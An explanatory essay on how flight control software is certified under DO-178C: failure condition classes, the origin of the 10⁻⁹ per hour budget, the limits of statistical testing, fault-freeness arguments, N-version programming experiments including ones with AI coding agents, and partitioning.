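# High-assurance software for aircraft control: how it is verified, what it costs, and why the cost limits complexity

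## Flight control software and the rules it must satisfy

Flight control software turns a pilot's commands into movements of an aircraft's control surfaces: the elevators that pitch the nose up and down, the ailerons and spoilers that roll the aircraft, and the rudder that swings the nose from side to side. A fault in this software on an airliner could kill everyone aboard. Aviation authorities therefore approve it only after the manufacturer produces evidence that it does what it is meant to do and nothing else. Engineers call software built to this standard high-assurance software.

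The main standard for flight control software is DO-178C, published jointly by RTCA, a US organization that writes aviation standards, and its European counterpart, EUROCAE. The two most important authorities are the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). Producing evidence that the software meets the standard accounts for much of its cost, which limits how much software a manufacturer can afford to put in charge of the control surfaces.

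### From the stick to the control surface

In older airliners, steel cables ran from the cockpit to the control surfaces or to the hydraulic valves that moved them. In a fly-by-wire aircraft, computers carry the commands instead. The Airbus A320, which entered service in 1988, was the first airliner to do this with digital computers.

Suppose the pilot of such an aircraft pulls back on the stick. Sensors at its base measure how far it has moved and send that as an electrical signal to the flight control computers. The computers also read airspeed, altitude and angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air) from probes on the fuselage, and rates of rotation and acceleration from gyroscopes and accelerometers. A program called the control law combines all this. On the A320 in normal flight the stick position does not stand for an elevator angle. It stands for a load factor, the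 number of g the pilot wants the aircraft to pull, and the computer works out the elevator angle that will deliver it. Much simplified, the calculation is

$$\delta = K_1 (n_c - n) + K_2 \int (n_c - n)\,dt + K_3\, q$$

where δ is the elevator command, n_c the load factor the pilot wants, n the load factor the aircraft is pulling, and q the rate at which the nose is rotating. The first term reacts to the present error, the second removes any error that persists, and the third damps the motion. The gains K change with airspeed, because a given elevator angle has more effect at high speed.

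The command then goes to an actuator, a hydraulic ram attached to the elevator. A valve lets fluid in on one side of the piston, which moves the elevator until a position sensor shows that its angle matches the command. The cycle repeats many times a second whether or not the pilot touches the stick, so the computer also corrects for a gust before the pilot feels it.

The control law is a fairly small piece of mathematics. A large part of the program handles failures. It compares duplicate sensors and decides which to use, detects when an actuator has stopped responding, hands over to another computer, and falls back to a simpler control law when reliable data are no longer available. US rules require the aircraft to alert the crew whenever such a fallback significantly changes how it handles.

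Fly-by-wire aircraft carry several computers for this reason. In the A320 each one contains two halves that calculate the same thing separately; if they disagree, the computer disconnects itself and another takes over. That protects against a broken chip, but not against a mistake in a program that every computer runs, since all the copies will make the same mistake at the same moment. The FAA's safety guidance, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), defines a failure as an event after which a part no longer works as intended, and an error as a mistake, for example in requirements, design or implementation, that may cause failures. It also counts any set of failures as a single failure if the manufacturer cannot show them to be independent, so three computers failing because of a shared programming error would count as one failure.

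### Failure conditions

Safety engineers first identify what could happen to the aircraft, then ask which parts might cause it. A failure condition is a harmful effect on the aircraft or the people in it, caused by one or more failures or errors. The FAA and EASA sort failure conditions into five classes and set the likelihood they will tolerate for each.

| Failure condition | Effect | Likelihood allowed | Average probability per flight hour |
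|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable | 10⁻⁹ or less |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin; a crew too overloaded to rely on; or serious or fatal injury to a few people other than the flight crew | Extremely remote | 10⁻⁷ or less |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin or rise in crew workload; possibly injuries | Remote | 10⁻⁵ or less |
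| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin, slight extra work, some discomfort | Probable | 10⁻³ or less, with no calculation required |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience at most | No limit | No limit |

Engineers calculate the probability as an average over the whole fleet. They divide the number of times they predict the condition will occur in the lives of all aircraft of the type by the total hours those aircraft will fly. The figures are orders of magnitude, and for the two most severe classes the FAA may accept a calculated result up to three times the limit.

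Different failures of the same function can fall in different classes. Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, points out that a function that misbehaves, or acts without being commanded to, is often more dangerous than one that stops. If an autopilot disconnects with a loud warning, the two pilots are left flying by hand, but if it lowers the nose near the ground without warning, they may have no time to act.

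The rules also require that no single failure, however unlikely, can cause a catastrophic condition. Designers must assume that any one component will fail on any flight and show that the aircraft survives it. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), the rule change that produced the current US text, also tightened the treatment of failures that go unnoticed when they occur, known as latent failures. If a backup computer fails unnoticed, for example, the aircraft flies normally, but one more failure could be catastrophic. Where two failures together would be catastrophic and one of them could stay hidden for more than one flight, the manufacturer must show that adding further protection is impractical. It must also keep the probability that the hidden failure is present to 1 in 1,000 or less, and the probability of the remaining failure to about 10⁻⁵ per hour.

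Neither limit is enough alone, because the probability of the hidden failure multiplied by the hourly rate of the second failure must also be no more than 10⁻⁹ per hour. In the FAA's worked case, if the hidden failure is present with probability 10⁻³, the second failure can occur at a rate of at most 10⁻⁶ per hour. If the second failure occurs at 10⁻⁵ per hour, the probability that the hidden one is present must be at most 10⁻⁴.

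### Where one in a billion comes from

The figure of 10⁻⁹ looks like a measurement, but it is a budget divided into equal shares. Rushby explains it with an imaginary fleet. Take 100 aircraft of one type, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years:

100 × 3,000 × 33 = 9.9 million hours, or about 10⁷.

Give each aircraft 10 systems, and each system 10 failure conditions that could be catastrophic. That makes 100 conditions. If none of them is to occur in the life of the fleet, their combined rate must stay below about one in 10⁷ hours, and an equal share for each is

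10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per hour.

If all 100 conditions were exactly at their limit, one catastrophic event would be expected in the fleet's lifetime. The scheme relies on most conditions on a real aircraft being well below the limit, as designers intend.

Regulators reached the same number from accident records. According to the FAA, British officials certifying Concorde in the 1960s estimated that severe accidents occurred about once per million flight hours and that aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of them. They concluded that the total rate of system-related catastrophes should stay below 10⁻⁷ per hour. Adding up every hazard on the aircraft to check that total proved onerous, so they assumed there were no more than 100 catastrophic conditions and allowed each a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour. The FAA adopted the approach in 1982. EASA concedes, in *CS 25.1301 Function and installation* and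 the system safety paragraphs that follow it, that regulators chose the number 100 "arbitrarily".

These assumptions are out of date for some aircraft types, which manufacturers now build in the thousands. A fleet of 5,000 aircraft, each flying the same hours as Rushby's 100, would accumulate about 5 × 10⁸ hours, and a full budget of 100 conditions at 10⁻⁹ would then permit about fifty catastrophic events. For a fleet that large, the wording of the rule is stricter than the number, because an extremely improbable condition is one that nobody expects to occur in the life of *all* aircraft of the type. The FAA therefore treats the number as an aid to judgment. A calculated 10⁻⁹ is not enough if experience indicates that the condition can happen, and the agency says the figures are not targets for the accident rate. It has kept them because aircraft designed this way have proved acceptably safe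 in service.

That is a reasonable defense of the method but a weak one of the 10⁻⁹ limit. The limit has spread anyway, and the International Federation of Airworthiness repeats the division by 100 and describes an EASA plan to apply the same limit to electric air taxis carrying passengers over cities.

### From the airworthiness rule to the software standard

The legal requirement is section 25.1309 of the US airworthiness standards for large airplanes, whose current text took effect on September 26, 2024. The European rule, CS 25.1309, has nearly the same content. EASA adopted the common criteria for hidden failures in January 2020, and the FAA followed in part so that manufacturers selling in both markets would not have to satisfy two sets of requirements for one design. Both rules set out what the aircraft's systems must achieve, but neither mentions software. Developers use industry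 guides that the authorities recognize to work out what the rules require of the code.

Two of these come from the engineering society SAE International, and both have revisions dated December 20, 2023. *ARP4761A Guidelines for Conducting the Safety Assessment Process on Civil Aircraft* (2023) covers the safety analysis. In the functional hazard assessment, engineers list every function of the aircraft and classify the effects of each one stopping or misbehaving. They then work downward from each hazardous condition with fault trees, which are diagrams of the combinations of smaller failures that could produce it, and upward from the failure of individual parts. They also check that failures they have treated as independent really are.

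The companion guide, SAE International's *ARP4754B Guidelines for Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems* (2023), covers how to turn the results of the analysis into requirements for each system, confirm that the requirements are right, and verify that the design meets them. EUROCAE publishes the European equivalent as ED-79B. Some documents still in force, including EASA's guidance on 25.1309 as amended in 2021, cite the older ARP4754A and the original ARP4761.

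Safety engineers stop looking for hazards inside a system when they reach a component such as the program in a flight control computer. They set requirements for that component, and its developers must show that it meets them. DO-178C covers this step for software, and DO-254 covers it for complex electronic hardware. Rushby stresses that DO-178C's objectives all concern correctness with respect to the requirements. If the requirements are wrong, a program that meets them perfectly will still do the wrong thing. Something close to this happened in the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, when software responded to one faulty sensor by pushing the nose down, largely as its designers had specified.

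Engineers can estimate how often a pump will break from the record of similar pumps. But a program does not wear out, and no practical amount of testing can measure a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour or cover every state of a complex system. In place of a failure probability for software, the authorities accept development assurance, which is planned, systematic work that gives adequate confidence that developers have found and corrected their errors. The worse the possible consequences of a failure, the more of this work they expect.

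### The software levels

DO-178C expresses that scale as five software levels, also called design assurance levels. The worst failure condition to which the software could contribute generally determines the level, although the design of the surrounding system can change the result. Each level has a number of objectives, which are things the applicant (the company seeking approval) must show, such as that tests cover every requirement or that the source code follows the design. For some objectives, someone other than an item's author must check it, and the applicant must document the separation.

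| Software level | Worst failure condition | Objectives in DO-178C | Of these, with independent checking | Objectives in the older DO-178B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 30 | 66 |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 18 | 65 |
| C | Major | 62 | 5 | 57 |
| D | Minor | 26 | 2 | 28 |
| E | No safety effect | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Papers written before 2012, including Rushby's, give the DO-178B counts in the last column, and some later papers copy them. RTCA issued the first DO-178 in 1982, revision A in 1985, B in 1992 and C around the start of 2012. Revision C kept most of B's text. One of its additions made explicit a previously hidden level A obligation to verify any compiler-generated machine code that cannot be traced to the source code.

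Level A has 71 objectives and level B has 69, but the two extra ones are demanding. One concerns machine code that cannot be traced to source code. The other is modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), under which tests must show that each condition in a decision can by itself change the outcome. Level A also requires an independent checker for 12 more objectives than level B does. The largest drop is between levels C and D, where 36 objectives are removed, including those for reviewing the source code.

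Traceability means recording links in both directions between requirements, code, tests and test results. A reviewer can then start from any line of code and find the requirement that justifies it, or start from a requirement and find the test that checks it. Code that traces to no requirement is suspect, because nobody has considered what it might do.

The standard lets a company choose its own programming language, tools and order of work, provided that it writes down its plan, follows it and meets the objectives. Supplements adapt the objectives to particular techniques. DO-333, for example, covers formal verification, which is mathematical proof, checked by a computer, that software meets a written specification. A company's first project is hard because the standard gives no list of tasks to follow, and a consulting industry has grown up to supply one.

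DO-178C is also formally voluntary. Both authorities accept it as one way to gain approval, and an applicant may propose another. The alternative must serve the purpose of whatever it replaces, and Rushby found that purpose hard to establish under DO-178B because the standard did not give the reason for most objectives. A companion document, DO-248C, now gives a rationale for each objective. Even so, a company that departs from the standard must persuade the authority to accept its alternative, and it can't be sure of the answer until late in an expensive project.

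### Who approves the software, and who checks

The FAA and EASA approve flight control software only as part of a complete aircraft or engine, because they define failure conditions by their effect on the aircraft. The same software failure might be harmless in an aircraft with an independent backup and catastrophic in one without it. A supplier can sell a component with its DO-178C evidence, but the aircraft manufacturer still has to show that the evidence fits the new installation.

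For a new aircraft type, the authority and the applicant first agree on the certification basis, which is the applicable rules plus any special conditions for unusual features. The applicant then proposes how it will show compliance. The software work goes through reviews known as stages of involvement, normally one on the plans, one during development, one during verification and one at the end.

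The volume of evidence is far too large for government staff to read in full. EASA charges applicants fees for its work. Rushby wrote in 2011 that the FAA does not, and that it relied for much of the oversight on Designated Engineering Representatives, whom the agency approves but the companies employ. He granted that this can look like a conflict of interest, but argued that these engineers know their systems better than an outsider could and that the arrangement makes many more people available for the work. He also credited the small number of experienced suppliers and the close involvement of Boeing and Airbus with them, so the standard may not be the only reason for the good record of aircraft software.

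By the time of the 737 MAX crashes, large manufacturers had moved much of the work into company units that make findings on the FAA's behalf. After the crashes, critics argued that Boeing's unit had been too exposed to pressure from its managers. In 2020 Congress required the FAA to approve the individual members of such units. It also directed the agency to press applicants to clearly document failure modes and how quickly pilots would respond to them, and the FAA included that instruction in its 2024 guidance on 25.1309.

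## Deciding what evidence can show a one-in-a-billion failure rate

A manufacturer that wanted to prove by testing that a flight control program meets the 10⁻⁹ limit would have to run it for about three billion hours without a failure. If a program fails at a steady average rate of λ per hour, the chance that it runs for t hours without failing is e^(−λt). To be 95% confident that the rate is below 10⁻⁹, the tester needs a run so long that a program failing at exactly that rate would have had only a 5% chance of getting through it:

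$$e^{-10^{-9}\,t} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad t = \frac{\ln 20}{10^{-9}} \approx 3 \times 10^{9}\ \text{hours}$$

Three billion hours is about 342,000 years on one aircraft flying day and night. A fleet of 5,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need 200 years. For 99% confidence, the total is 4.6 billion hours. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) quotes both totals from IEC 61508, a general industrial standard for safety-related electronics. If the program fails even once during the test, the tester has to correct it and start again.

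### Attempts to shorten the test

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated the testing time for a stricter target, a 10⁻⁹ chance of failure over a ten-hour flight. A single unit that just met this target would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure. With 10,000 units on test, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years to appear. Butler and Finelli then examined the ways engineers had hoped to avoid such long tests.

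One approach was to extrapolate. Testers run a program until it fails, fix the bug, run it again, and fit a curve to the falling failure rate. In one experiment, a program's chance of failing on any one input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. A program that reads its inputs ten times a second needs that chance to be about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ to meet the ten-hour target. According to the fitted curve, this would require removing 23 bugs, and the last would take 340,000 years to appear. For the six programs in the experiment, that wait ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

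Frequent bugs turn up first and leave the rare ones behind, so each further gain in reliability takes more testing. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) describes this pattern in a command and control system. Between its 40th and 130th failures, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold, while the average time between failures grew less than fourfold.

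Another idea was to have separate teams write three versions of the program and use the majority's output. If each version fails once in a million executions and the failures are independent, two will fail together about three times in a trillion. At one execution a second, that gives a failure rate of about 10⁻⁸ per hour. If the failures are not independent, Butler and Finelli calculate, the rate could be as high as about 10⁻² per hour. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of one program ran on a million inputs and failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, probably because different programmers find the same inputs difficult. Testers also cannot check independence at the level that matters, because if two versions fail together once in ten million hours, a test lasting a century would probably not detect it. Voting does reduce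 failures, but nobody can say by how much in a system this reliable.

Simulation looks more promising now than it did in 1993. A thousand computers, each running the program a hundred times faster than real time, would simulate three billion hours in less than three and a half years. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), which looks back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini accept that emulators have made much longer tests feasible, but point out that the doubt is then about the test equipment and whatever decides that each answer is correct. Rare combinations of conditions trigger the faults that matter at 10⁻⁹, and the people who build the simulator may overlook the same combinations as the people who wrote the program.

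### What prior belief and service history add

Testers do not usually start from total ignorance. A program from an experienced team using careful methods deserves more trust than one from an unknown source, and Littlewood and Strigini asked how far that trust could make up for missing test hours. Their method is Bayesian: it begins with how likely an observer thinks each possible failure rate is, then adjusts those beliefs in light of the test. For an observer with no prior opinion who has seen t₀ hours without failure, they get

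$$P(\text{no failure in the next } t \text{ hours}) = \frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has an even chance of running another 1,000 hours without one, and about one chance in a thousand of running another million.

A strong prior opinion improves the answer, but the answer then depends almost entirely on that opinion. In one example, a tester has run a program for 1,000 hours without failure and wants to conclude that it has a 50% chance of running for a million hours without failure. To do so, the tester must have put that chance at about 46% before the test began.

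Past projects are the obvious source for such an opinion. If a development method has succeeded n times out of n, and the observer had no prior view of the method, the chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes out of ten give 11/12, or one chance in twelve that the next program misses its target. Even this is optimistic, because success means meeting the ultra-low failure rate, and few past projects have data to show that they did. Combining a good track record with a long failure-free test gives more confidence than either alone, but Littlewood and Strigini found the improvement modest.

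Hours in service count as evidence just as test hours do, and a popular aircraft accumulates many. Under the conditions Daniels and Tudor set out, they count only if the same version of the program runs on the same hardware and is used in the same way, with a reliable system for recording failures. Any change to the program restarts the count unless the developer can show that the change does not matter.

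They also reject the assumption behind all these calculations, that a program is equally likely to fail each time it runs. In their example, a program has a 16-bit counter that wraps round to zero and causes a wrong output, so it works 65,535 times in a row and fails on the next run. Defenders of the statistics reply that they can treat each flight as a single trial, and that one flight's result is usually independent of another's. That is reasonable for a program that restarts before each flight, but less so for one that carries data over from one flight to the next. Salako and Muhammad (2025) report in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* that even small departures from independence can change the results significantly, which would mean that three billion hours may be too few.

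### Why more evidence of correctness could mean fewer failures

DO-178C does not require any of this. It treats methods for predicting software reliability as not trustworthy enough, and states that developing software to a given level "does not imply the assignment of a failure rate". Rushby points out that this creates a puzzle, because the safety target is a rate but the evidence concerns only correctness. It isn't obvious why checking a program's requirements more thoroughly should make it fail once in 10⁹ hours rather than once in 10⁷.

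He credits the answer to Bertolino and Strigini, and separately to Littlewood. They propose that the extra evidence raises the probability that the program has no dangerous faults at all, in which case it will never fail dangerously however long it flies. A faultless program in this sense does what its requirements should have specified, whereas a correct program does only what they actually specify.

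Let p be the probability that the program is faultless, and q the probability that it fails on any one flight if it is not. The probability that it gets through n flights without failing is

$$P(n) = p + (1 - p)(1 - q)^n$$

The second term shrinks toward zero as the number of flights grows, but the first stays constant. So the chance of surviving the whole life of the fleet never drops below p.

Bertolino and Strigini (1998), in *Assessing the risk due to software faults*, consider a fleet of 400 airliners that each make 300 flights a year for 30 years, or 3.6 million flights in all. If a program were known to fail once in ten million flights, the fleet would have a 70% chance of never having a failure, which is a poor result for a catastrophic condition. A second program has a 99% chance of being faultless and a 1% chance of containing a fault that causes a failure once in 100,000 flights.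 It is just as likely as the first to fail on its next flight, since 0.01 × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻⁷, but it has a 99% chance of never failing over the life of the fleet. Nearly all the doubt about the second program is whether it contains a fault, and careful checking of requirements and code can reduce that doubt.

Testing still matters for the unlucky 1%, because a few realistic tests can expose the worst faults. Bertolino and Strigini cite the Space Shuttle, whose software first arrived with a fault that had more than one chance in a hundred of appearing at startup, and the Ariane 5 rocket, whose guidance system was certain to fail on its first flight.

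*Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini, 2014) uses the formula to explain how certification can work. A new type may make only about 1,000 test flights, far too few to predict how it will perform over a lifetime of perhaps a hundred million flights. But authorities need confidence only in the first six months or so, when few aircraft are flying. If those months pass without a failure, that record becomes evidence for the next six, when the fleet is larger.

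Suppose a program has a 99% chance of being faultless, has made 1,000 clean test flights, and will make 9,000 airline flights in its first six months. The worst fault it could have would cause a failure about once in 3,900 flights, which is rare enough to slip through the tests but common enough to show up soon afterward. Even if any fault it has is of this kind, the chance of a failure in those six months is only about 0.7%. Without the tests it could have been 1%, so most of the confidence comes from the 99% chance that the program is faultless.

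Nobody knows whether 99% is right. Bertolino and Strigini thought that claims above 90% could be plausible for a very simple program, such as one that compares a sensor reading with a threshold, or where a proof rules out a few specific kinds of failure. An airliner's flight control software is far more complicated. Rushby and colleagues proposed asking certifiers to estimate, out of 100 systems that had met a given group of objectives, how many would ever fail because of a fault those objectives should have caught. They also proposed counting the systems in service that had never failed in that way, and admitted that both methods had weaknesses. Povyakalo and Strigini note that evidence about the development process is often the only support offered for a claim that software will rarely fail, and that current knowledge does not justify using it this way.

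### How much credit DO-178 deserves for the safety record

The best evidence for DO-178 is that airliners are very safe. Rushby wrote in 2011 that investigators had not ascribed any crash in passenger service to software error. Since the 737 MAX crashes, that statement needs narrower wording. One version, from Daniels and Tudor, is that no airliner has been destroyed in passenger service because software developed to DO-178B failed to implement its requirements correctly. Levy and Perl (2026) still use wording close to Rushby's in *Bounding the Black Box*, a proposal for certifying AI systems, where they repeat that no recorded commercial crash has been attributed to a failure in software certified under DO-178.

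The narrow version is probably true, and it is good evidence that DO-178 produces code that matches its requirements. It is weaker evidence for the argument about faultless software, because a wrong requirement counts as a fault in that argument, and by that measure the MAX software failed twice.

The record also covers fewer hours than it seems to. Daniels and Tudor count 27,012 commercial jets in service. If each flew 3,000 hours a year, the fleet would take 37 years to reach three billion hours, even if they all ran the same program.

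Even before the MAX, Rushby doubted that the record showed a failure rate near 10⁻⁹ per hour. Software had played a part in one accident with serious injuries and in several lesser incidents, and the programs involved must have flown far less than 10⁹ hours. He put the overall rate at perhaps 10⁻⁷ per hour, or worse. That rate is partly due to the huge amount of whole-aircraft testing that manufacturers do anyway, without counting it toward DO-178. If that testing holds the failure rate of a faulty program to 10⁻³, then DO-178 need only have reduced the chance of a fault to about 10⁻⁴ to give an overall rate of 10⁻⁷.

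Even 10⁻⁴ may be too optimistic. If only one program in 10,000 had a dangerous fault, several incidents would suggest that the industry had certified tens of thousands of programs, unless much of the software involved in them was below level A.

Other things could explain the record too. Rushby lists the thorough investigation of every accident and incident, with the lessons going into later standards, and the slow pace of change, with new generations of aircraft 10 or 20 years apart. He also lists the industry's few experienced suppliers, but he worried that outsourcing was weakening this advantage because manufacturers were sending software work to firms with no tradition of safety and supervising them less closely than before.

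Pilots also deserve some credit. *The Efficacy of DO-178B* (Daniels, 2014) describes a Boeing 777 that pitched violently after a unit supplying air and motion data failed. The pilot disconnected the autopilot and landed normally. Daniels suspects that airlines have relied on automation less than people suppose, and that crews are getting worse at coping when it fails.

Defect rates for each software level would help to separate these causes, but Daniels could find no public figures for any level. The closest evidence was Andy German's analysis of software for the C-130J military transport, which used tools that examine code without running it. German found no significant difference in the rate of anomalies between level A and level B. This casts some doubt on the idea that meeting more objectives makes a faultless program more likely, although not every anomaly is a dangerous fault, and levels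 A and B differ by only two objectives and some independent checking.

Daniels proposed taking an existing open-source program, having one team verify it to level D and another to level C, then B, then A, and comparing the number of defects found at each step with the effort spent. He was concerned that companies under pressure to cut costs argue for dropping some objectives, and that without such data they could drop one that prevents accidents.

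## Setting the software level and keeping the critical part small

Safety engineers set the software level before anyone writes the code. They start from what the aircraft has to do and work down to the computers, and the resulting design largely determines how much code has to meet level A.

### From functions to levels

In the functional hazard assessment, engineers consider each function independently of the computer that will perform it. They ask what happens if the function stops, if it stops without the crew noticing, and if it acts when it shouldn't. They repeat these questions for each phase of flight, because a fault that is harmless at cruising height can be fatal near the ground.

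These simplified entries are for an imaginary airliner. The stabilizer is the small wing at the tail. Pilots or computers tilt it to take the load off the elevators, which is called trimming.

| Function | What goes wrong | Effect | Failure condition | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move the elevators | Stops completely | Crew cannot control pitch | Catastrophic | A |
| Move the elevators | Elevators go to full travel on their own | Loss of control or structural failure | Catastrophic | A |
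| Trim the stabilizer automatically | Stops, with a warning | Crew trims by hand | Minor | D |
| Trim the stabilizer automatically | Runs nose-down on its own | Depends on how soon the crew stops it | Major to catastrophic | C to A |
| Show passengers a map | Stops or misleads | Inconvenience | No safety effect | E |

The most severe possible failure sets the software level. If a trim runaway could be catastrophic, that sets the level, even if losing automatic trim is only a minor problem. The severity of a runaway depends on what the assessment assumes about pilots. If they can be relied on to stop it within seconds, it may be only major, and the software then needs much less evidence.

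Assessments of this kind tend to miss faults that arise between systems. Hecht, in *Safety of Fly-by-Wire Systems*, collects FAA directives on software faults found in service. In one case, some warnings about a failed autopilot channel never reached the display, so a second failure could have driven the controls to full deflection. In another, the computed position of the aircraft shifted when the number of working inertial units changed. Responsible companies had built these systems and tested them at several levels, and Hecht thinks the likely cause was incomplete requirements. He recommends listing everything that flight control exchanges with other systems, such as electric power, cooling and thrust. Each exchange is then broken into specific questions, such as how long the power may drop out while the electrical system reconfigures itself, and the questions are ranked. He concedes that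 testing every abnormal state of one system against every abnormal state of its neighbors may cost too much.

Once engineers know the class of each failure condition, they look for a design that needs less level A code. Under SAE's ARP4754 guides, if a catastrophic condition can happen only when two independently developed items both go wrong, the applicant may develop one to level A and the other to level C, or both to level B. Either item may still need a higher level because of the failure conditions it could cause alone, and the work of showing that the two are independent stays at level A.

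Using two level B items saves little money, because level B requires almost as much evidence as level A and the developer has to build two items. Pairing a level A item with a level C item saves money if the level A item is small and the level C item, which needs far less independent checking, is large.

### Redundant computers and paired channels

The simplest protection against a computer breaking down is to install more than one. If each breaks down on average once every 10,000 hours, the chance that two break down in the same hour is about 10⁻⁸, and for three it is about 10⁻¹², provided that nothing makes them fail together. The copies need no new control law, but they add weight, wiring and power consumption, and they need extra code to compare their outputs and decide which to use.

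That code is itself level A, and it is hard to get right. The Boeing 777 that pitched up violently in 2005 was one of Hecht's cases. Its inertial unit had redundant sensors, but the software used data from sensors that had already failed. Every version of the software had the fault, but it had caused no earlier incident.

Three computers can vote, so that two outvote a faulty third. Alternatively, computers can be paired, like the two halves of each A320 computer. The command half drives the actuator and the monitoring half checks it. The computer disconnects itself only if the two halves differ by more than a set amount for longer than a set time. This turns a wrong command into no command, which is usually much safer because another computer can take over. Pairing requires twice the processors and at least one spare pair, and the threshold is hard to choose. If it is too tight, healthy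 computers disconnect in rough air, and if it is too loose, a wrong command reaches the elevator.

Neither arrangement helps if every computer runs the same faulty program, so Airbus made the computers different. The A320 has two computers that normally drive the elevators and ailerons, and three that drive the spoilers and can take over the elevators. The two types come from different manufacturers and use different processors. The command and monitoring halves of each type also run different programs, making four in all. The later A330 and A340 have three primary computers and two secondary ones, which run a simpler control law. Airbus therefore has to write, verify and maintain several programs that do much the same job.

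Boeing made a different choice for the 777, which entered service in 1995. It has three primary flight computers, each with three processors from different manufacturers. All nine processors run the same source program, translated into machine code by three different compilers. This protects against a flawed chip or a compiler bug, but not against a mistake in the program. Boeing had considered separately written programs but decided against them. If the primary computers all fail, or the pilot switches them off, simpler electronics set the control surfaces directly from the position of the control column.

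Whether Airbus's extra programs are worth paying for depends on how often programs written separately make the same mistakes.

### The Knight and Leveson experiment

For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson asked students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, to write the same program without discussing it. The program reads simulated radar echoes, applies 15 geometric conditions and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each student received 15 worked examples for debugging, and each finished program had to pass 200 random tests. Each student's program got a different set of tests so that the testing would not filter out shared mistakes. The experiment produced 27 programs of 327 to 1,004 lines.

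Knight and Leveson ran all 27 versions on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a trusted version from an earlier project. Each input produced 241 outputs to check, including intermediate results. They estimated that a million inputs equaled about 20 years of real use, because each one represented an unusual event that a radar would detect only about every ten minutes.

Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But at least two programs failed on the same input 1,255 times. Independent failures would have produced about 127 such inputs, by the calculation in The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). On two of the 1,255 inputs, eight programs failed.

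About half of the 45 faults involved two or more programs. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is valid in exact arithmetic but not with a computer's rounding. More than one programmer, when checking whether three points lie on a straight line, handled the case where the angle at the chosen point is zero but forgot the case where it is 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are harder than others, and that testing also tends to miss the mistakes people make there. They did not blame the specification, which an earlier experiment had already debugged.

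Voting still cut the failure rate by a factor of almost 20. The average program failed on about 700 inputs in a million, and the average group of three, taking a majority vote, failed on about 40. The published failure counts imply that if the programs had failed independently, the average group would have failed on only about one.

In the bitter dispute that followed, Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a pioneer of the technique, and three of his former students argued that the programming had been casual, the testing inadequate and the problem too small, and that their own experiments had given different results. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* pointed out that none of the UCLA experiments had tested whether programs failed independently. The UCLA study that the critics relied on most had used six programs and 1,000 inputs, and its 64-page specification had dictated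 the algorithms, leaving the teams little room to differ. The reply also noted that every shared failure in the Knight and Leveson experiment involved programs from both universities. By then, a NASA-led experiment with 20 programs from four universities, in which one of the critics took part, had also rejected the hypothesis that programs fail independently.

Knight and Leveson have the stronger case on independence, but they claimed less than their critics supposed. They said that their result applied to one small program, that larger programs might behave differently, and that multiple versions might still be useful. They objected to using multiple versions in critical systems on the basis of calculations that assumed the versions would fail independently. They also asked whether spending the money on testing or formal verification would improve safety more.

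Extra versions now cost less because AI systems can write them. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the same specification to AI coding agents. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the acceptance test. At least two of these 48 programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if they failed independently. Groups of three failed on an average of 131 inputs, compared with 387 for single programs, and 68% of the groups never failed.

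Those averages overstate the benefit of voting, because one very poor program accounted for more than half of all the single-program failures and voting easily masked them. Voting did not mask the most common mistake, which was to calculate the circle passing through three points instead of the smallest circle containing them. The groups that failed at least once did so on more than 400 inputs on average, about as many as most of the faulty programs did alone.

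*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern across 12 AI models and 224 short programming problems. Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain possible if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs came from the same model, that share fell below 30%. Mixing models helped more than mixing programming languages.

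Dissimilar programs are useful to an aircraft designer, but their failure rates should not be multiplied together. They give good protection against compiler and processor faults, some protection against coding mistakes, and none against a wrong requirement that both teams follow. They help more when the aircraft can fly safely without the function they control. The slat and flap system of the Airbus A310, which Knight and Leveson describe, runs two programs on different microprocessors and disconnects if they disagree, because the aircraft can land safely without it. Even if both programs fail on the same input, the system disconnects safely as long as their wrong answers differ.

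### Partitioning and simple monitors

Older aircraft had separate computers for each function, which kept faults from spreading. Newer ones run many functions on shared computers, which saves weight and space. Under DO-178C, a less critical program should meet the same software level as a more critical one on the same computer, unless the developer can show that it can't disturb the more critical one.

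Partitioning is the usual way to show that less critical software cannot interfere with critical software. The operating system gives each program its own area of memory, which the processor stops other programs from altering, and a fixed slot in a repeating schedule. A program that overruns loses the processor when its slot ends. Suppose a computer holds 30,000 lines of code that move the elevators and 120,000 lines that record maintenance data. Without partitioning, all 150,000 lines need level A. With it, only the 30,000 lines and the operating system do. The supplier may be able to reuse the operating system's verification evidence on other aircraft.

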